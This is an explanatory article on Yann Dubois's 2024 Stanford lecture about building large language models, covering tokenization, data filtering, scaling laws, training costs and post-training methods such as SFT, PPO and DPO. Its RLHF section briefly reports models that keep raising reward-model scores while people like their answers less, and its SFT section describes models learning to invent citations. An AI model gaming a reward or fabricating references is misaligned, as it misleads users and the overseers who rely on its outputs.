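# Yann Dubois's 2024 Stanford lecture "Building Large Language Models"

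## The lecture of August 2024 and its reception

Yann Dubois, then a doctoral student in computer science, gave the guest lecture "Building Large Language Models" at Stanford University in August 2024. He explained how to make a system like ChatGPT. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Dubois divided the work of building one into pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text from much of the internet, and post-training, a later and far smaller stage that turns the network into an assistant. The recording appeared on YouTube at the end of August and became a widely watched introduction to the subject.

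Dubois gave the lecture in CS229, Stanford's general machine learning course. The summer calendar, Stanford's *CS 229* (2024), runs from linear regression in June to reinforcement learning in early August. One course list dates the talk to 13 August, but the calendar, which Stanford drew up in advance, has no session on language models and sets that day aside for closing advice and exam review. Two remarks in the talk are still consistent with that date. Dubois mentioned a lecture a few weeks earlier on transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and the calendar lists one on 29 July. He also told the students that very large models do not overfit (memorise their training examples and do worse on new ones), then added that overfitting does exist for the exam, which was on 17 August.

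### Yann Dubois

Kim's *Building Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) reproduced Stanford's description of Dubois as a fourth-year PhD student of Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto who worked on making AI effective when resources are scarce. He had most recently been part of the Stanford team that trained Alpaca, a small assistant model, on answers from an OpenAI model. The other half of his research was on evaluation. In *Scalable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guest talk to another course on 23 September 2024, he discussed using one language model to evaluate another.

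Dubois came to the field indirectly, as he told the podcaster Matt Turck in a May 2026 interview, transcribed as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He studied biomedical engineering in Switzerland and, during an exchange in Canada in 2017, came across word2vec, an algorithm that places words with similar meanings near each other in a vector space. He wrongly believed that English was more or less a solved problem for computers, so he went to the Singapore company Grab to work on languages with little data, including Khmer, Thai and Vietnamese. He then did research in several countries, did a doctorate at Stanford, worked briefly at a startup, and joined OpenAI.

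By the time of the interview, Dubois co-led OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team. The team decides which improvements from other groups go into a model's final training run and carries out that run. It also works on abilities that matter for every use of the model, such as following instructions or judging how long to think about a question. Turck said the team had contributed to the reasoning models o3, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.5. In 2024, Dubois was still describing the industry largely from outside it, which affects how far some of the lecture's claims can be relied on.

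### What a language model is

The fullest written record of the talk is Coconote's automatic transcript, *Understanding Large Language Models (LLMs)*. It is reliable for the argument but not for names and numbers. For example, it renders "Claude from Anthropic" as "Cloud from Entropic".

Dubois began by defining a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words, parts of words or characters that the model reads and writes as single units. The model estimates how likely a sentence is to be said by a person or to appear online. In his example, a good model gives "the mouse ate cheese" a lower probability than "the mouse ate the cheese" because the grammar is slightly off, which takes some knowledge of syntax to detect. It should also give "the cheese ate the mouse" a lower probability, because cheese cannot eat. That sentence contains the same words as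 "the mouse ate the cheese", so the model cannot tell them apart by counting words and must have learned something about mice and cheese.

Nobody can store a probability for every possible sentence. Current models therefore build the number up one token at a time, with the chain rule of probability:

p(x1, ..., xL) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · p(x3 | x1, x2) · ... · p(xL | x1, ..., xL−1)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For the mouse sentence, the model multiplies the probability of "the" as the opening word, of "mouse" after "the", of "ate" after "the mouse", and so on. The rule involves no approximation, but Dubois stressed that it is only one way to write down a distribution. Models that use it are called autoregressive, and their whole task is to predict the next token.

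The network first turns each token in the context into a vector. The transformer turns these vectors into a representation of the context, and a final layer maps that to one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability distribution over the next token. A student noticed that the output must be as long as the vocabulary and asked how to add new tokens later. Dubois, admitting some exaggeration, said that you basically can't, which is why the vocabulary should be chosen carefully at the start.

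Training is a classification task. If the next word in the training text is "cat", the loss, known as cross-entropy, is −log p(cat | context). This is about 0.69 if the model gave "cat" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make "cat" more probable in that context and every other token less probable. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, summing these losses over a whole text gives −log p(x1, ..., xL), so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the probability of the training text.

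A language model generates text by sampling. The model gives a distribution for the next token, and the program draws one token from it, appends that token to the context, and repeats. Training does not need sampling, since the text already contains the correct next token. One drawback of the loop, which Dubois pointed out early, is that a longer answer takes proportionally more steps to generate.

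Dubois also spent longer than most introductions do on how text is split into tokens. Whole words make poor units, because a misspelt word would have no token and because languages such as Thai put no spaces between words. Single characters would work but make sequences very long, and the computation in a transformer grows with the square of the length. Byte pair encoding, a common compromise, starts from characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. The average token is three or four letters long. One odd side effect is that a number such as 327 may get its own token, so the model does not process its digits separately as a person doing sums would. Dubois thought the field might drop tokenizers in five or ten years, if new architectures arrive whose computation grows less steeply with length.

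### Five components, and which of them matter

Dubois named five things that go into training a language model: the architecture, the training loss and algorithm, the data, the evaluation, and the systems that make the model run efficiently on modern hardware. He said academic researchers work mostly on the first two, but argued that "what matters in practice is mostly the three other topics", which is where most of industry puts its effort.

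He gave his main support for this later, in the part on scaling laws, the fitted curves that predict a model's loss from its compute, data or size. On logarithmic axes, these curves are nearly straight lines. A small change to the architecture, such as a new activation function, shifts the line slightly without changing its slope. Training for ten hours longer or waiting for the next generation of chips can make up the difference. Better data improves the curve much more.

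Dubois then turned to "the bitter lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In his retelling, more compute reliably gives better models and compute reliably gets cheaper, so methods that can make use of more compute matter much more than clever refinements. Dubois said that he had not understood this at the time and included himself in the criticism of academia: "I was one of those researchers for a large part of my career." He advised the students to do simple things well and then scale them up.

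The argument is persuasive about small refinements but weaker about architecture and algorithms in general. Dubois's own example of a scaling law compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and the transformers did better on both slope and starting point. Choosing between the two is a major architectural decision. His supervisors' course on building language models from scratch, CS336, has since presented the bitter lesson differently. According to Summify's summary of the opening lecture in spring 2026, the lesson is that "algorithms that scale are what matters", and at large scale a 5% gain in efficiency can be worth millions of dollars. That is hard to reconcile with dismissing such gains and training for ten more hours.

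The evidence about industry was also thin. When a student asked how many people it takes to prepare the data, Dubois guessed 15 out of about 70 on Meta's Llama team, but said he did not have a good sense of the number. Asked how often companies repeat their fine-tuning data, he said he did not know. Joining OpenAI has changed his emphasis somewhat. The Transcript Desk's transcript shows that in 2026 he still held that the simplest method that lets one scale up compute usually wins, and thought that plenty of people now work on data while evaluation remains neglected. But he also attributed a big part of recent progress to reinforcement learning. That belongs to the second of his five components, one of the two he had told the students mattered less.

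### What the lecture left out

Dubois deliberately left out architecture, because the class had already had its lecture on transformers and he thought there was far more material online about them than about the other four components. He also set aside inference, which means running a finished model for its users, as "another entire lecture", though he told a student that it is very expensive.

Other gaps were due to lack of time. Dubois left only the last few minutes for systems, which he considered one of the three most important components. He explained how graphics processors trade speed on a single task for throughput on many, why 16-bit numbers are good enough for most of the arithmetic, and how operator fusion performs several operations on a piece of data before sending it back to memory. He apologised for the pace and said he hoped some of the audience could follow. He gave one sentence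 each to tiling, parallelisation (splitting the work across many processors) and mixture of experts (networks that use only part of their weights for each token), saying only that they are important.

Dubois closed with a list of topics he had not covered: user interfaces, models that handle images and sound, misuse, the possible shortage of text on the internet, and the legality of collecting it. He had mentioned copyright earlier as one reason companies keep quiet about their training data, but did not go into the law. He did not discuss misuse further, although he did show a model refusing to write a hateful tweet. He recommended three Stanford courses, CS224N for background and history, CS324 for deeper reading, and CS336, in which students build a model themselves. He warned that CS336 has a heavy workload. Stanford also puts recordings of that course on YouTube.

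### Reception

The most specific view count comes from a poor source. Summarised Essays' *Stanford CS229 — Building Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), a machine-written summary from late May 2026, gives 2 million views, 21 months after the video went up on 27 August 2024. The figure is round but plausible. The rest of the page needs more caution. It includes a section on speeding up inference, which Dubois declined to cover, and attributes to him a quotation about what will "make or break a model" that does not occur in the transcript.

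Two million views is a lot for a university recording. In Stanford's *CS25 V4* (2024), the organisers of a seminar on transformers said that their class with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had passed 500,000 views and was Stanford's second most popular YouTube upload of 2023. Some explainers made for the general public have drawn more. Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, with counts from August 2026, lists 8.4 million views for Karpathy's "Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT" of February 2025 and 4 million for his one-hour introduction of 2023. An animated explanation of transformers by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown had 11 million.

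Other speakers besides Dubois covered the whole process in a single talk. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face gave a talk on building language models in 2024, and Raschka's one-hour presentation, *Developing an LLM*, runs from the dataset to fine-tuning and also covers the ways of evaluating a model and the caveats of each.

Public responses to the lecture are mostly notes by people who watched it on their own, with little sign of syllabuses that assign it or reviews that criticize it. *Agent 02*, a detailed set of notes from December 2025, follows the talk topic by topic. Saltmarch's *The Art and Science of Building Large Language Models*, a write-up for practitioners, called it "dense, insightful". *Building Large Language Models (LLMs)*, by aman, expands running notes into a beginner's guide, which opens by explaining that a model learns by reading massive amounts of text, "often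 the entire internet!" In the lecture, Dubois asked what that phrase could even mean, then spent a good part of the talk on how much of the internet has to be thrown away.

That slip suggests that the recording is hardest for newcomers where Dubois relies on what his students already knew. They had studied machine learning for seven weeks and had been introduced to reinforcement learning the week before, so he could use terms like "softmax" and "cross-entropy" without explaining them. A YouTube viewer may have none of this background. The students' questions help, since many are ones a beginner would ask, and he answered them at length.

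View counts do not measure learning, and nobody appears to have tested what viewers of this lecture retain. The closest available figure comes from the Hacker News discussion *CS336*, where one commenter described organising a group to work through that course from its videos and online materials, one lecture a week. More than 30 people started and 8 were left by the last session. CS336 requires far more work than a single lecture, so the dropout rate may be different for Dubois's audience.

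## Pretraining, from the scaling laws of 2020 to 2026

Pretraining takes most of the time and money spent on a model. In September 2025 Dubois gave a newer version of the talk at Berkeley, where he said this stage took months and more than $10 million of compute. Classic post-training took days and more than $100,000, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre that ran the course. Pretraining starts with the tokenizer, which Dubois called extremely important and thought people discussed too little.

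### Byte pair encoding

Whole words work poorly as tokens when text contains misspellings or a language doesn't put spaces between words. They also make the vocabulary impractically large, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and a model keeps a separate vector for every entry. Single characters avoid that problem, but they mean almost nothing on their own, so the model has to learn how letters form words before it can learn much else. Dubois taught a compromise called byte pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Language researchers adopted it in 2016.

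Dubois worked through the algorithm on a corpus of five words. The phrase "tokenizer text to token index" fits nearly all the counts he read out. Each character starts as its own token, which gives 25 tokens (ignoring spaces) drawn from ten different letters. The algorithm counts neighbouring pairs and merges the most common one, t and o, which occurs three times, into "to". Several pairs then tie at two occurrences each. Merging them builds "tok", "toke" and "token" in turn, and joins e and x into "ex". Every remaining pair occurs only once, and the phrase is down to 14 tokens. The words "token" and "to" are now single tokens, while "tokenizer" is token-i-z-e-r, "text" is t-ex-t and "index" is i-n-d-ex.

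A real tokenizer does this on a much larger corpus until it reaches a vocabulary size its designers chose. For GPT-2 that was 50,257 tokens, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 128,000 for Llama 3. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so the model can read more text for the same compute. The small tokens stay in the vocabulary after each merge, so the model can still spell out a word with a typo. In practice, a preliminary step also prevents merges across spaces, which Dubois described as a computational shortcut very specific to English.

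Dubois's complaint that numbers get arbitrary tokens has some experimental support. A book chapter from the technical publisher Manning compares two models learning arithmetic. The model with a token for each digit learned faster and made fewer errors than the one with an ordinary byte pair tokenizer. Python uses leading spaces to mark structure, and older tokenizers handled those spaces so strangely that models also struggled with code. Dubois said fixing this was one of the big changes in GPT-4.

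### From web crawl to training set

To show what "all of the internet" means, Dubois displayed a random page from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. The page advertised high-performance servers and broke off mid-sentence. Developers download such an archive or crawl the web themselves, then extract the text from the HTML. Mathematics is hard to extract. Meta found that many pages show formulas as images, so it kept the images' text descriptions.

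Next the developer removes unwanted material. Companies keep long lists of sites they will not train on, and use small classifiers to find personal information. A student asked why developers don't keep hate speech in the data and penalise the model for producing it. Dubois replied that this happens later, in post-training, because pretraining is only meant to model how people write. Deduplication then removes menus that forums repeat on every page, copies of the same page under several addresses, and passages from popular books that appear thousands of times. Meta even deleted lines that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed some good text along with the cookie warnings, but Meta still found strong improvements in its tests.

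Simple rules remove more of the bad pages, such as those with only three words, with ten million, or with unusually long words. Dubois called the next step "a very cute trick". Pages that Wikipedia links to are probably decent, so the developer trains a classifier to tell them from random pages and keeps the pages that resemble them. Meta used this method and a more compute-intensive one. It had Llama 2 label a sample of documents by quality, then trained a smaller, faster model to predict those labels.

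Finally, developers sort the text by domain and decide how much weight to give each one, usually favoring books and code over entertainment. Dubois mentioned the belief that code improves general reasoning, but said that people usually express this belief in a "very hand-wavy way". Meta's final mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

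At the end of the run, the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and trains on the best text available, such as Wikipedia. By 2026 Dubois was calling this kind of stage mid-training and, according to The Transcript Desk, said all open-source models have one. Its value seems to depend on the model. When Meta added the practice questions from a school mathematics benchmark to this stage, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 24% higher on held-out questions, but its largest model barely improved.

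Dubois told the class that this filtering shrinks the crawl 100 to 1,000 times, adding "if I'm not mistaken". But the sizes he gave, one petabyte before filtering and about 80 terabytes after, differ by a factor of only about 12. For FineWeb, a public dataset he used as an example at Berkeley, the factor is about 13. According to *Lecture 01*, a set of notes on that talk, simple document filters cut FineWeb from 200 trillion tokens to 36 trillion, deduplication to 20 trillion, and further filters to 15 trillion.

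The mistake may instead be the petabyte figure. Lau (2025), in *Pretraining of Foundation Models*, reports that one Common Crawl release from 2023 contained 3.4 billion pages and took up 456 tebibytes uncompressed. At that average page size, the 250 billion pages Dubois mentioned would fill about 37 petabytes, some 460 times the final 80 terabytes. His range is plausible if one starts from raw HTML, most of which is not text. Measured in tokens of extracted text, the reduction is closer to 13-fold.

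### Scaling laws

Once the data is ready, the developer must choose how large a model to train and for how long. Dubois took the method from a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They found that the loss on unseen text follows a power law, L = a · C^(−b), where C is the training compute and a and b are constants found by experiment. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log L = log a − b · log C. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor. If b is 0.05, that factor is about 0.89, an 11% cut. The loss also falls along similar lines with more data or more parameters (the adjustable weights in the network).

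When a student asked about a plateau, Dubois said there was no empirical evidence of one anytime soon, though most people expected it eventually. He added that the line had no mathematical need to bend. That is doubtful, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss cannot fall to zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula for N parameters and D tokens:

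L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second and third terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but E, the unpredictability of the text itself, does not. The straight line is a good approximation only while the loss is well above E.

Scaling laws let developers use small models to decide how to train large ones. Dubois asked the students to imagine having 10,000 GPUs, the graphics processors that do the training, for one month. Under the old procedure, they would train 30 models for a day each and release the best, which would have had only one day of training. Under the new one, they spend three days training small models of several sizes to learn how settings such as the learning rate should change with size, then spend the other 27 days training one large model. Developers can compare architectures in the same way, as Dubois did with transformers and LSTMs. The slope of an architecture's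 scaling line matters more than its starting point, because an architecture with a steeper line will overtake one that starts ahead of it.

Meta did much the same for Llama 3. It trained small models with at most 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), then extrapolated to a budget 3,800 times larger. It also forecast the large model's score on a benchmark of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

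### Chinchilla and the rule of 20

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mainly on model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer by fixing nine compute budgets and training models of many sizes at each, with more tokens for the smaller models so that total compute stayed the same. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models were too small to make full use of the text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. A line through the nine best sizes predicts the best size for larger budgets.

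This method implies that model size and data should grow almost equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made models trained on less text perform worse than they could have. Hoffmann and colleagues made only one large-scale test of their prediction. They compared Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

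Dubois summarised the result as 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND operations. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², or N = √(C/120). For a budget of 1e23 FLOP, the best model has about 29 billion parameters and should be trained on about 580 billion tokens. In Coconote's transcript, Dubois reads "100B" off the chart for this budget, which is more than three times too large. A budget of 1e24 would give 91 billion parameters, so he may have misread the chart by one gridline.

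The optimal ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. From its own experiments, Meta estimated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that the loss curves flatten around the optimum as compute budgets grow, so missing it slightly raises the loss only a little.

Companies also depart from the rule to make models cheaper to run. Chinchilla's ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model, which grows with its size. Dubois said that including this cost raises the ratio to around 150 tokens per parameter. With 1e23 FLOP, that gives a model of about 10.5 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, which costs roughly 2.7 times less per token to run than the 29-billion-parameter version. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of open models, gives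 a formula for the resulting increase in loss, fitted to Chinchilla's results. At a ratio of 150, the increase is only about 2.3%.

Developers of small models have since gone far beyond 150. The table uses figures from Hoffmann and colleagues for the first three models and from Meta for Llama 3. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the figure for Qwen3, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

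| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |

Under the rule of 20, the compute that went into Qwen3-8B would have paid for a model of about 120 billion parameters.

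In 2026 Dubois qualified the case for small models. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and he said that a larger model usually needs fewer of these tokens. Its work can also be split across GPUs in more ways. A larger model can therefore make the whole system cheaper to run, which the 2024 calculation did not account for.

### What Llama 3 cost

Dubois ended this part of the lecture by estimating the cost of Llama 3 405B, which he considered the best open model of the time. He calculated the training compute as six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8e25 FLOP. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at about 400 trillion operations a second, so training would have taken 26 million GPU-hours, or about 70 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $52 million. He added $25 million for 50 employees at $500,000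 each, for a total of around $75 million, give or take $10 million.

Dubois's compute estimate was close. Meta's table, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, shows 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 19% more than he estimated. Dubois knew the published figure was about 30 million and guessed that Meta had met "some challenges". Meta did report 466 interruptions over one 54-day stretch, most of them from hardware faults. At 30.84 million hours, his total cost estimate would rise to about $87 million, which covers the final run and salaries but not the smaller experiments that preceded the run.

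Dubois estimated carbon emissions of 4,000 tons of CO2, or 2,000 return tickets from New York to London, which is less than half the 8,930 tons Meta reported. The extra GPU-hours explain little of the gap. At 700 watts per chip, Meta's figure implies about 0.41 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and Dubois's about 0.22, so he seems to have assumed much cleaner electricity. Meta also reports a "market-based" total of zero because it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy, as NVIDIA explains beside its copy of the table.

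Dubois pointed out that 3.8e25 FLOP was below 1e26, the level at which an executive order by President Biden required developers to report to the government. He thought Meta had stayed under the threshold to avoid scrutiny. Meta's paper mentions no such motive. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting requirement. California's AI safety law SB 53, signed that September, uses the same threshold of 1e26 operations to define a frontier model.

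### Using the hardware efficiently

GPUs' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their speed at moving data, so their processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Engineers measure how much of a chip's capacity they use by dividing the observed throughput by the theoretical maximum. Dubois said anyone should be very happy with 50% and recalled about 45% for Llama; Meta reported 38 to 43%. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data to move, and training is noisy enough that the lost precision hardly matters. The weights stay in 32 bits because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding. Without operator fusion, a program that takes the cosine of a number twice sends the intermediate result back to the GPU's main memory and fetches it again. Dubois said a single command in the programming library PyTorch fuses such steps automatically and makes a model about twice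 as fast. At Berkeley, he also had time to cover parallelisation. Naive training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so even a model of that size has to be split across several chips.

### The data wall

The trend towards more tokens per parameter makes the shortage of text worse. A model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and 150 trillion at a ratio of 150. *L16 LLMs*, Batra, Kira and Xu's slides for a university course in spring 2026, cites rough estimates of 50 to 100 trillion tokens for web text in all languages, and only 3 to 5 trillion for high-quality English. *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization* (2025), a set of notes on the 2025 edition of CS336, says the leading labs are moving from a shortage of compute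 to a shortage of data.

One response is to train on the same text several times. In 2024 Dubois said that nobody did this with large models yet, because there was still more or less enough text. Chinchilla's formula doesn't account for repetition, because none of the training runs it was fitted to repeated any data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the number of distinct tokens and the number of tokens processed as separate variables, and uses them to refit five published sets of experiments, including Chinchilla's.

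Dubois recalled in May 2026 that about two years earlier he had thought pretraining was starting to hit a wall. Close to that time, he told students in the lecture that scaling curves showed no sign of one. The two views can be reconciled because a scaling law predicts what more data would achieve, whether or not the data exists, and he had also warned the class that the internet might not have enough.

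By 2026 Dubois thought the field had not quite hit the data wall. His main example was Anthropic, whose models performed very well and which he took to be significantly larger because of their price per token. Price is a weak guide to size, since it also reflects profit margins and hardware. Dubois would not discuss OpenAI's own pretraining in detail, but he said companies had found various ways around the shortage of real text, and that synthetic data, which models generate, can work. He had long believed that training on images and other media would greatly improve reasoning. He still expected some benefit, but conceded that Anthropic's models were "incredibly smart" without being the strongest at handling those media.

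## Post-training, from ChatGPT to reasoning models

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A pretrained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is often not an answer. Dubois gave the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, because questions on the internet often appear in lists of similar questions.

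Dubois called this "alignment", meaning getting a model to follow its users' instructions and its designers' wishes, such as refusing to produce toxic text. In AI safety, the word usually also covers whether a system pursues what people intend even when nobody is checking or when it is more capable than its supervisors.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the pretraining loss to different data. People write questions and the answers they want, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. A student asked how a few thousand examples could have so much influence after trillions of tokens. Dubois replied that developers train on the new examples alone instead of mixing them with the pretraining data. They start from the pretrained weights and raise the learning rate again after it has fallen to almost zero.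 Training on a single sentence enough times would even produce a model that generates only that sentence.

Because good answers are slow and expensive for people to write, Dubois and his colleagues had a model write most of them for Alpaca in 2023. They started from 175 examples written by people, used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 more, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the result. A student doubted that this method could keep working indefinitely, and Dubois agreed that purely machine-written text would probably stop helping after three or four generations. He expected people to edit model-written drafts instead, though he said he had little evidence for this.

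The number of fine-tuning examples turned out to matter little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Crowdworkers rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. With a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 2,000 to 32,000 examples hardly improved the answers. Dubois inferred that SFT teaches format, not knowledge. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate every kind of internet user, including those who answer questions properly, and SFT only trains it to imitate that kind.

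### Format or knowledge

The experiment with 32,000 examples only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale, which doesn't test knowledge, and all the examples came from Stack Exchange, a single group of question-and-answer sites. Other changes to the data did help. Filtering the examples for quality raised the score by half a point, and adding 30 sample dialogues to the 65-billion-parameter model's training set raised its share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

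Dubois, Li and colleagues found a similar plateau in *AlpacaFarm* (2023). They compared models by how often people preferred their answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. LLaMA 7B won 7% of these comparisons before fine-tuning, 44% after training on 10,000 examples, and 41% after training on 52,000.

Scores on separate skills give a better test. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) reports results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after SFT. Its score on the academic test MMLU rose only from 52.0 to 55.4, much as Dubois's account would predict, but its reasoning score rose from 37.0 to 47.8 and its coding score from 30.7 to 45.1. The base model may already have had these skills but been unable to show them in the form the tests required, though benchmark scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

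Later critics have made a similar complaint about the "superficial alignment hypothesis", Zhou and colleagues' name for the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), earlier studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not that alignment itself is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have relied on three kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is, and that a good prompt is. Without agreed definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", it is hard to say what would refute the hypothesis.

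Dubois has since described a larger role for SFT. In his September 2025 Berkeley lecture, he still said that teaching style and instruction following takes about 10,000 examples, as sha-huang (2025) recorded in *LLM Agents Overview*. But he also listed tool use and early reasoning among the things SFT can teach.

### The limits of imitation

SFT trains a model to copy people, so their abilities limit how good its answers can be. Dubois said he could tell which of two books he preferred but could not write the book he wanted to read. Collecting ideal answers is also expensive, because writing one takes far longer than choosing between two existing answers.

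He found a third problem more interesting, which is that correct training data may teach a model to make things up. One of his examples asked for a short introduction to monopsony, a market with a single dominant buyer. Suppose the person who wrote the answer cited a real book that never appeared in the model's pretraining data. Because the model has no information about the book, the example trains it to produce a plausible-looking reference.

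Dubois presented this as a hypothesis in the lecture, and his later support for it is still mostly argument. In 2026, according to The Transcript Desk, he credited the explanation to John Schulman, main author of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and added that reinforcement learning should correct the habit. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and training penalises invented citations because they are almost never right.

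That works only if whatever scores the answers can detect made-up ones. The scoring must also make "I don't know" worth more than a guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

In figures from Ivison and colleagues, SFT raised Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 32.7 to 56.6, and the best preference training raised it to 71.5. These scores neither confirm nor refute Schulman's explanation, because repeating a popular myth is a different failure from inventing a reference.

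### Reward models and PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written answer with a choice. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each instruction, and a person picks the better one. A developer could use the choice directly as a reward of plus or minus one, but that would not show whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Developers therefore train a reward model, r, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a numerical score. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

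P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))]

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If y1 scores one point more than y2, the formula predicts that people will choose y1 73% of the time, rising to 88% if the difference is two points.

The next step is to train the language model to earn high scores. Pushing this too far does harm, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of human judgement. In AlpacaFarm, models trained on human choices got better up to a point. After that their reward scores kept rising while people liked their answers less. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

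maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log[p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

Here p is the model in training, p_start is the fine-tuned model it began as, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to do this for ChatGPT. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value network, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of answers that score above the estimate and lowers the probability of the rest, and it limits the size of each update.

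Dubois called reinforcement learning in practice "such a mess". *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists two of the reasons: the value network adds computation, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. Dubois and colleagues ran into such problems in AlpacaFarm. Standard PPO code normalised its estimates over small batches, which made training unstable. The value network worked much better when initialised from the reward model than from the fine-tuned model. The best β was 0.02 with human feedback but 0.002 with simulated feedback. Still, PPO raised the model's win rate with human judges from 44% to 55%.

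### Direct preference optimization

Dubois then presented a simpler method from Stanford, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had introduced the year before. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. For a preferred answer yw and a rejected answer yl, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(yw | x) / p_start(yw | x)) − log(p(yl | x) / p_start(yl | x))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference is 5, the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the loss is 0.47. Before training both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69.

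Dubois summarised the method as making the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, but the formula doesn't strictly require both. If the log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 1 and that of the rejected one by 6, the difference would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, even though the preferred answer had become less likely.

DPO comes from solving the reward objective exactly. For any reward, the best possible model is

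p*(y | x) = p_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(x, y) = β · log[p*(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z(x), because both answers have the same prompt. What remains contains only the language model's own probabilities, which DPO fits directly to people's choices.

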